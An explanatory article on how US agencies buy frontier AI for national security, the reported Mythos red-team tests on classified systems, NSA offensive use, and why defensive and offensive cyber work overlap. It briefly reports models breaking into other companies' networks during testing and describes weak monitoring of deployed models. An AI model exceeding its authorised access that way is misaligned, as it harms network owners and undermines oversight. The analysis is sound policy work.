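# Government procurement of frontier AI for national security, and the risk of facing the same capabilities

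## What does a state buy when it buys a frontier AI model for national-security work?

In government procurement of frontier AI for national security, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and military commands buy the most capable general-purpose AI models for their own use. Analysts use the models to sift intelligence, staff officers to draft plans, and cyber units to look for weaknesses in computer systems. Private companies develop the models mainly for commercial customers, so the state buys a variant of a product that banks, software firms and the public can also buy. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where defence and intelligence agencies have used such models since 2024 and lawsuits have made part of the paperwork public.

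### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then produce prose, computer code or instructions on request. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. A model connected to tools such as a command line or a browser can work as an agent, taking actions over many steps with little human direction.

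A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone break its security, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and that has no fix. Organisations run red-team exercises, which are authorised attacks on their own systems, to find such weaknesses before an enemy does.

A classified network is a government network for secret information. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts its cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 is the standard for classified data, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official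 name for the most highly classified systems.

### Forms of purchase

An agency can get access to a model in several ways, which differ in who holds the weights, who can change the model, and who can read the logs of users' prompts and the model's answers.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who can update the model | Who sees the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the supplier's cloud | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier, within contract limits, and the agency |
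| A copy inside a classified cloud | The government or its cloud contractor | The supplier prepares a new version; the government decides whether to install it | The government and its contractor |
| A specially tuned government version | Depends on where it runs | The supplier does the tuning; after that, depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | The agency or its contractor | The agency or its contractor |
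| Supplier engineers in the agency | No change | Engineers assist with whichever form the agency has | Engineers, as far as clearance and contract allow |

The best-documented case of a model copy inside a classified cloud is Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude models for national-security users, because Anthropic and the government agreed on the facts when they fought over it in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out those facts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the model, and its usage policy is a contractual promise with no technical means of enforcement.

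Ramasamy, who set up the Anthropic team that fits Claude into defence systems, described how the model is deployed in a court declaration that AIChief reported. According to the declaration, a third-party contractor runs the model on a government-secured system with no connection to outside networks, and Anthropic cannot switch it off remotely or push an unauthorised update. Anthropic said in a later filing, covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

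OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its post about the classified deal it signed in February 2026. OpenAI says that the models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, and that it runs and updates the safeguards, which consist of refusals trained into a model and the filters and monitoring that limit what it will do. It says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the agreed limits, which implies that OpenAI can see something of how the department uses the models. The post doesn't specify whose servers hold the weights. Outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI sees, because the post is the seller's own description and the Pentagon blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section when it released the contract.

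Tuned versions exist because the commercial product refuses some of the work that agencies do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the set-up. Claude Gov came with looser rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, the policy for defence users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, neither of which the commercial policy allowed in the same way. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract papers also mention "Mission Models" for national-security use, in wording about refusals that OpenAI and the Pentagon say never reached the final contract.

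Open weights give the buyer the most independence because no supplier can withdraw the model, change it or watch its use. But everyone else, including foreign intelligence services, can also download and alter the same model. The Pentagon came to this option late. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, called open-source models a new effort for the department when he announced a set of classified-network agreements in May 2026.

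Under any of these arrangements, the state can also get expertise by having the supplier's engineers work in the agency. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use the system, and allows them to work in combatant commands and in theatres of operations.

### US purchases from 2024 to late 2026

Claude Gov became available to the Department of Defense in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic has since said that national-security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The company waited 18 months for the clearance it needed to support Top Secret work.

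The larger commitment came in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to CDAO (2025), the money was for "agentic AI workflows", meaning agents that carry out staff or operational tasks, across intelligence, warfighting and office work. The announcement also lists other ways the same kinds of model reach users, including an Army workspace for language models and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from the software company Palantir. A soldier may therefore use a frontier model within another contractor's product without the soldier's unit having a direct contract with the model's developer.

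The ceilings are a poor guide to spending. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a compilation of federal award data, shows that the department committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI's agreement at the start, in June 2025. The total was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, or one per cent of the ceiling, although the end date had moved to June 2027. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-operations headquarters, made its own deal with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists that deal at $3.5 million, more than the public record shows for the first agreement.

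Most military staff encounter these models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work at Impact Level 5. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the portal had 1.3 million users by May 2026 and almost 1.7 million by July. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil joined Gemini at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

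Accounts of what users can do on GenAI.mil conflict. The Pentagon counted "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the portal by May. In September, however, an official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the models to other software, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's figure probably counts chat assistants with saved instructions, which do far less than software that acts on a network. Some units have gone further. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the head of a Pentagon AI task force said an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, but he gave no details of the task or of how his team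 measured the reduction.

Next, on 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to put their AI on classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, "for lawful operational use". The list includes both model developers and the cloud and chip companies that would host and run the models. Breaking Defense noted that some firms were still finalising contracts that day and that the Pentagon gave no prices or dates of availability.

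Anthropic was missing because it had refused to let the department use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the department had responded with a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. Until then, Claude had been the only one of the portal's original partner models used on classified networks. By September 2026, Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and he told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute. A federal court in California had ruled against the government in August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenge, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

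Smaller purchases have also continued, some of them expressly for cyber defence. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the integrator World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot of agents that read network sensors and act against intruders faster than a human operator can. More than 100 companies had applied, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). The department has not settled how commercial AI should enter classified networks in general, and it began studying the question after the relevant agreements were made. An October memorandum from Michael, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, orders a 12-month study of security approvals, procurement rules and how vendors access customer data on those networks.

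### What the contract papers require

The official announcements gave few details of the 2025 awards. More came out in September 2026, when a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to refine their models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

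Under these terms, the companies give the department access to their best language models, brief it on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies may receive test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI, all of which could teach them a good deal about what the department finds difficult.

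One clause requires the companies to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. It makes sense to ask them because a developer sees its unreleased models months before anyone else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that a company reporting on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts published so far have offered little evidence. Her objection is a better reason for the department to limit its reliance on the forecasts than to stop collecting them, provided that someone independent also tests the models.

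The papers record the companies' obligations but not what they delivered. The government redacted the deliverables it added in later amendments, and the release includes a classified-network contract only for OpenAI. The documents on Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but such a section would belong in their classified agreements, which are still to come.

### Why prototype agreements are fast, and which checks they skip

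All four 2025 awards are prototype agreements, which the Pentagon makes under its "other transaction" authority. Congress gave this authority to the department's advanced research agency in 1989 and later extended it to the whole department. An ordinary defence contract must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has many compulsory clauses. In a prototype agreement, the two sides write only the terms they want. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes this as starting from a "blank sheet of paper".

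For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred agreements that they could negotiate, revise as the work went on, and sign promptly. Policy now favours other transaction agreements, which allow this flexibility. According to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), the defense secretary made them the default for software programmes in March 2025, and an executive order the next month set a general preference for them alongside a first preference for commercial products. The department committed over $18 billion through such agreements in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016.

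The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* lists clauses that officials may change or leave out, including those on audits, cost accounting standards, payments, intellectual property and termination. Cost accounting standards require a contractor to keep its books in a form the government can inspect, and OpenAI's award record lists its agreement as exempt from them. Whether an agency can audit its supplier, keep using a model after a dispute or modify what it has bought depends on what its negotiators thought to include in the agreement.

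The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, still imposes some checks. Officials must use competition as far as practicable. They must also meet one of several conditions. The easiest for an AI developer is that a company outside the traditional defence industry plays a significant part. A project that the department expects to cost between $100 million and $500 million needs written approval from the head of the contracting office. Congress must receive 30 days' advance notice of a project expected to cost more than $500 million. An agreement that reached its $200 million ceiling would therefore need the written approval but no advance notice to Congress.

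Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the audit office examine the companies' records. A company is exempt if it has signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the past year. The contracting office can also waive the requirement if it tells Congress why. The exemption favours newcomers to government work, the firms that prototype agreements are meant to attract.

A fast prototype award can also lead to production work. If the department chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can give them the follow-on production work without a second competition. However, of 18 weapon projects that GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production. Officials said that these contracts gave them more insight into costs and less risk of overpaying.

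Khlaaf argued in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that the four awards moved faster than military test and evaluation normally allows, and pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational test office. But the type of contract does not determine how much testing a system gets, because the department sets its review procedures separately. A prototype agreement can require rigorous tests, but it does not do so by default, and a test office with half its staff has less capacity to insist on them.

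### The buyer's problem

None of these forms of purchase yields a model that is useful only for defence. A model that can find vulnerabilities to repair can also find them to attack. The Pentagon has wanted both uses. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, while Project Griffin is meant to keep intruders out. Tuning and contract terms can change what the model will do for a given user, but they do not separate its defensive skill from its offensive skill.

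The state does not get exclusive use of that skill. Its suppliers sell closely related models to companies and individuals at home and abroad, and rival developers sell similar ones. Government networks run large amounts of commercial and ageing software with the kinds of flaw these models detect. By the time the contract papers came out, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. A government that buys a frontier model can use it to find weaknesses in its own defences, but other customers, or a thief who copies the weights, can gain much the same ability at about the same time.

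## What did tests of Mythos on classified US systems show?

US intelligence agencies' tests of Mythos are the best-known case of a government using a frontier model to test its own defences. Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The agencies tested it on classified systems some time between April and early June 2026, and an unnamed official has said that it found vulnerabilities within hours. A senator has said that a general told him Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems, but an unnamed official has disputed that account.

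### The senator's remark and the officials' corrections

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the committee's official page for the hearing, lists four witnesses, and Rudd was not one of them. Warner was relaying a conversation held elsewhere, and Rudd did not have to answer questions about it at the hearing.

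The remark spread widely after The Economist cited it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) summarised a correction that the magazine's defence editor then posted on X. A US official had told the editor that Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was part of a red-team exercise on internal networks. The correction does not make clear exactly what Warner got wrong. Red teams are authorised to try to break into systems, so the attack could have been part of an exercise and still have succeeded.

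On 23 June an official, also anonymous, gave the Associated Press a more specific account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic had run the tests with US intelligence agencies. Mythos found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

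An attacker who has found a flaw must still trigger it reliably, get past any other protections around the program and gain something useful, such as the power to run commands. Taking over a whole system often requires several exploits in a row. Many real flaws never lead to a break-in, because the attacker cannot reach the affected program or another control blocks the next step.

However, the official's narrow wording does not rule out exploitation after the first few hours, whether by the model or by people working from its findings. It also gives no number of systems, so it neither supports nor refutes Warner's "almost all".

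Everyone involved had a reason to slant their account. Officials had reason to play down an embarrassing result, and the two anonymous corrections may come from the same person. Warner cited the exercise to argue for compulsory evaluation of frontier models before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). His prepared speech of 21 July, published in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), again proposes mandatory testing of the most advanced models but omits the claim about classified systems, although it would have been his most striking example. He may have accepted the correction, or decided that he had already said too much about secret work.

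The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. The account from the AP's unnamed official deserves more weight than Warner's, because the official was describing the exercise itself and drew a technical distinction that Warner's sentence blurs. It is still one person's account of a test whose results nobody has published.

### Missing details that would change the conclusion

The officials did not describe how the agencies set up the tests or what the testers gave the model at the start. Depending on those details, the "within hours" result could be a routine finding or a very serious one.

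It is unclear whether Mythos was tested on live systems or on replicas. The Next Web writes that agencies ran the model against their own classified environments, which could mean either. A red team can attack a replica freely without interrupting anyone's work, and if the copy is faithful, the real system has the same flaws. But a replica usually has no ordinary users and perhaps nobody watching for intruders, so quick success there would be little evidence of whether the agencies would catch a real attacker. On live systems, red teams often agree not to exploit everything they find, in case they crash something that people depend on. If the agencies set such a rule here, the rule may explain the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them, rather than any limit of the model.

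Whether Mythos had access to source code matters as much. If it had the code and configuration files, it would have been doing code review, the task on which its public record is strongest. A foreign intelligence service would not normally have the source code of software written for the US government, although it could download any open-source components. If Mythos worked without source code, it must have inferred the flaws from compiled programs or from how running systems responded. An adversary with a comparable model could then attempt the same without first stealing anything.

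What the tests show also depends on where Mythos started. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet, so an outside attacker's hardest task is getting onto one. Testers who want to use an AI model on such a network must either bring the model inside or carry code, or a copy of the system, out to the model. Both arrangements skip that task, so the result would mainly show the harm that a disloyal employee or a compromised supplier, already inside, could do. It would also depend on whether the testers gave Mythos an ordinary user's account or an administrator's. If Mythos had started outside and crossed onto an isolated network by itself, the isolation would have failed, which would be far more serious. Neither official suggested that this happened, and The Next Web notes that nobody has claimed any real system was compromised.

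The amount of human help affects who else could repeat the result. Experienced testers can choose promising targets, discard the model's false alarms and combine separate flaws into a working attack. Some expert help seems likely, because the Associated Press's source described joint work between Anthropic and the agencies. If so, the hours reflect what a skilled team can do with Mythos. Another state's cyber service could probably assemble such a team, but a lone criminal could not. If the model worked unaided, anyone with access to it could run many copies at once, limited mainly by the price of computing.

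There is also no public baseline for comparing Mythos with human testers. Government red teams find weaknesses without AI, and if they would have found the same ones in a day or two, Mythos saved some time but found nothing the agencies could not have found without it. A comparison would need to cover the number of flaws, how serious they were and how many of the model's reports were false alarms. It would also help to know whether the networks' defenders noticed the activity.

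The exercise could have been mild or drastic. In a mild version, experts would have given Mythos the source code of a replica, and it would have flagged some flaws, as it has done for many software makers. In a drastic version, it would have started from an ordinary account on a live network, worked alone and taken over one system after another before anyone reacted. The Associated Press account fits the mild version and most possibilities between the two, but Warner's sentence is accurate only if something close to the drastic version happened. An agency deciding what to buy can reasonably assume that a frontier model, given some access, will quickly find flaws in classified systems, but public evidence doesn't justify assuming that isolating a network no longer protects it.

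### Evidence from software that outsiders can check

Mythos has a firmer record on ordinary software. According to The Next Web, in earlier evaluations it found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) mentions that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to help fix 271 security flaws. These results are easier to trust than those of the classified exercise because a software maker can reproduce a reported flaw before fixing it, instead of relying on Anthropic's account.

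Curry reports that Anthropic also says Mythos can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it enables people without expertise to create sophisticated attacks. The Firefox repairs don't show whether the claim about non-experts is true, because a flaw can be real and worth fixing even if a novice with the same model could never have turned it into an attack.

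Large totals also need careful interpretation. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic has counted 23,000 potential vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects. "Potential" means that someone still has to confirm each one, and some will turn out to be harmless or impossible for an attacker to reach.

This record partly applies to classified networks. The source code of OpenBSD and Firefox is public, so Mythos could read it. Government networks run much of the same software as everyone else, so a flaw in a widely used program is also a flaw in many government systems, even if nobody has tested those systems with a model. Other weaknesses are specific to one network, such as a reused password, an account with too many permissions, or a server connected to the wrong place. Attackers already inside a network often rely on such mistakes, and the number of flaws Mythos has found in public code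 is weak evidence of how well it would spot them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, assessed Mythos as substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web. The institute's view is more useful to a buyer than the developer's because the institute doesn't sell the model. However, a model can be the most capable one tested and still fail against a network whose defenders are watching and responding.

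Some practitioners think the attention to Mythos is misplaced. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the Trump administration to oppose its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They had a reason to stress the alternatives, since restricting one company's product makes less sense when similar products are available. But if they were right, the agencies would gain little safety from tightly controlling Mythos, because other models could find many of the same flaws.

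Later developments mostly support them. In June, Semafor put the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. In late August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) described a growing family of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers with capabilities similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed break-ins at other companies. These are more direct evidence of exploitation than anything public about the classified exercise, because the systems were real and their owners had not agreed to a test.

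By 22 June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had similarly warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months, not years, by speeding up both attackers and defenders.

### How the NSA has used Mythos

The exercise was one of several ways the NSA has reportedly used the model, and nearly everything public about them comes from anonymous sources. The first report, Axios' *Scoop*, cited two sources for the agency's use of Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic introduced in April. Anthropic had given it to around 40 organisations but named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model, but noted that other holders were mostly scanning their own systems for weaknesses. The NSA's British counterparts had been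 more open, saying that they had access through the AI Security Institute.

According to Curry, the NSA began with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's software, and by June was exploring offensive operations. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, describes how the agency compared Mythos with tools it already used during the Microsoft stage. Claw Times reports that a US official and one other person told Bloomberg that the model's speed and efficiency had impressed NSA staff.

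The account of offensive work comes from the Financial Times, which cited "people familiar with the arrangement". According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help staff use Mythos and adapt it for "specialized applications". The sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but they did not know whether the engineers were assisting in active operations. The Pentagon had by then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the ban did not cover the NSA's use.

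News outlets that retold the story disagreed about how far the work had gone. The Decoder and Semafor wrote that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive purposes, while Curry wrote that it had begun to explore doing so. Curry's more cautious account fits better with later reporting. According to Defense One, current and former officials told the New York Times in August that the NSA was still using Mythos experimentally. They said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks, evidently continuing its earlier work, and judging how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Their description leaves it unclear whether the NSA had tried the model on actual foreign networks or on reconstructions of them.

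Anthropic's part in this depends partly on what its engineers do. An engineer who shows analysts how to give the model clear instructions is providing customer support, while one who adapts it to the equipment on a particular foreign network is helping to prepare an attack, even if an NSA officer later decides whether to launch it. "Specialized applications" could mean either. Tom's Hardware takes the phrase to mean tailoring the model to particular kinds of cyberattack, but that is a guess. The engineers may also have affected the result on classified systems. If they had already arrived and took part, the test had help from some of the people who know Mythos best, and other users would probably need longer to get as much out of it.

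The NSA's access then proved unreliable. On 19 June some analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, the newer version, because of a government directive issued a week earlier to keep foreign nationals from using it. Two unnamed people told Defense One about the loss, and one thought the agency might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that the NSA's red teams no longer had Mythos at all, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme. But The Next Web reported that the NSA was authorised to keep using the model on classified networks. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If the red teams did lose the model, they could not use it in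 the meantime to check whether fixes for the flaws it had found were working.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made the agency's fullest public comment on 27 August, when he told an industry event in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the models the agency already uses or the companies it was talking to, but he promised that people would always check whether its use of AI complied with the law. An executive order from June requires the NSA and other security agencies to build classified tests of how well new models can hack. Those tests could supply the baselines and success rates missing from the Mythos exercise, but only people with a clearance would see the results.

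## Why is defensive use hard to separate from offensive use?

Defenders and attackers both want to know where a computer system is weak and what someone could do with the weakness. They do the same work to find out, and differ only in whether they then repair the flaw or exploit it.

### One workflow with two endings

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that Mythos, given a program and a short instruction, first reads the code and forms hypotheses about where it might fail. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls the results "candidates", meaning every distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produced before anyone checked it.

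Someone then has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, usually by feeding the program input that should trigger it. A model can easily do this for some flaws, such as a program writing outside its own area of memory, which tends to cause a crash or set off an automatic memory checker. But Mosk points out that no automatic test can confirm a missing permission check or weak cryptography, because the tester has to understand how the software should behave.

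A real flaw may still be harmless, so the next task is to show that an outsider can reach the faulty code and what they would gain. A working exploit is the most convincing evidence. Mythos built one for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The exploit would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers could take it as evidence that they should fix this flaw before others, but a fraudster would have built the same exploit to impersonate a bank.

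The two sides' work differs only from this point on. The defender writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else, publishes it and waits for users to install it. The attacker makes the exploit reliable, delivers it to a target, avoids detection and then steals or destroys something. A supplier can refuse to help with some of the attacker's work, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom, without hindering defenders much. But the weeks of expert labour that Mosk says Mythos saves would mostly have gone into the earlier work that both sides share.

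Even releasing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then attack users who haven't updated. Public warnings can also help attackers. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, published flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators this year. Its decoy systems recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

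### Where to draw the line

A government or supplier that wants to allow defence and forbid attack can make rules about the task, the user, the target or the technical environment.

A rule about tasks might let a model scan code and suggest repairs but not write exploits. It would stop people who lack the skill to disguise a request for a break-in tool. It would also stop penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report what worked. Ed Skoudis, who runs the penetration-testing company Counter Hack, says in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) that his team uses AI, including frontier models, to analyse source code. A tester's requests can look just like a criminal's, because the model cannot verify the contract that distinguishes them.

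Anthropic has tried two ways around this. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security professionals access without some of the usual safeguards, Techzine reports, so access depends on who the user is rather than on the task. Since August 2026, it has also let business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5 without giving them the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This prevents those customers from asking the model for an exploit after the scan. But unless the service checks who owns the code, a customer could submit a program that someone else depends on, and a skilled attacker could use the list of flaws to attack it.

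Rules on who can use a model admit known defenders and exclude everyone else. They keep out criminals who could not pass a background check, and they make misuse easier to trace. But they cannot separate defence from offence when one organisation does both, as the NSA does in its reported work with Mythos. Separate teams and accounts would help, but an analyst who learns of a flaw while defending a network still knows about it after transferring to the agency's offensive side.

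*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the Financial Times by saying that building a good attack is the best way to build a good defence. The argument has some merit, since every red-team exercise is an attack for defensive ends. But it would justify almost any offensive work, so an overseer can't use it to decide where to stop. Other governments have the same difficulty from the outside, and an article from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that an adversary can easily mistake defensive spying for offence.

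The agency could instead point the model only at its own systems. This rule is useful for an agent on a live network, because software can enforce a list of permitted addresses and logs can reveal breaches. It is much less useful when both sides run the same software. Anthropic (2026) lists, on its public disclosure dashboard, flaws that its models found in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, the OpenSSL encryption library, the nginx web server and the PostgreSQL database. An agency that tests its own copy of nginx may learn how to attack foreign servers running the same version without connecting to them. A foreign intelligence service can study its own copy and learn the same about American servers. The rule works better for software that one government wrote for itself and for mistakes specific to one network.

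The technical option is to isolate the model inside a sealed network, where it cannot reach outside computers and so cannot attack them directly, whatever its users ask. However, its findings are small and easy to carry out. Anthropic's record of a finding has fields for the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a digital fingerprint of the demonstration program. If a cleared employee takes such a record out of the building, anyone competent who reads it can repeat the attack without the model, the network or a clearance. The agency also cannot simply forbid all transfers of findings, because the maker of a commercial product cannot repair a flaw that nobody reports to it.

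These rules would still be worth using together, because a named user with a list of permitted targets on a monitored system has far fewer opportunities for misuse than an anonymous user. But the rules mostly govern who runs the model and how. They do much less to control the findings, which are what an attacker needs.

### Does more capability favour attack or defence?

No rule fully separates defensive from offensive use, so a government that buys these models should expect attackers to improve along with its own defenders. Scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more.

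In their model of software flaws, a system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker's discovery is useful only if the defender has missed that flaw, and the chance of this is (N − D)/N. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days, flaws the defender hasn't found, because the two lists hardly overlap. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and once the defender has found all 100, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while there are many gaps in the defender's coverage to exploit, and helps the defender later, as those gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe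 get the same pattern from a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border and a large one can fill the whole front.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that effort uncovers flaws at a steady rate until none are left. But two sides with similar AI tools might tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this would favour the defender, because more of the attacker's discoveries would already have a fix. New flaws favour the attacker, and the defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than programmers add them.

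The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If defenders have found 90 flaws but repaired only 30 by the time of an attack, D is effectively 30. An attacker who has also found 90 can expect 63 of them to still work. For a government, the speed of repair may therefore matter more than the quality of the AI model it buys.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a related objection, that the favourable long-run result assumes defenders will invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but many other organisations won't, and attackers who invest will gain against them. Government agencies with ageing systems and small security teams may be more like these organisations than like Google.

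Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues more generally that AI favours attackers. Many organisations have been safe because expert attackers were scarce and had to choose their targets. If AI makes expert work cheap, far more organisations will face it. Defenders get better tools too, but they must protect every point, while an attacker can concentrate on the weakest. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* agrees that attackers have long had the advantage across the system as a whole, but argues that policy could reverse this by favouring defences that protect many organisations at once, such as a patch for a widely used program, which can protect everyone who installs it.

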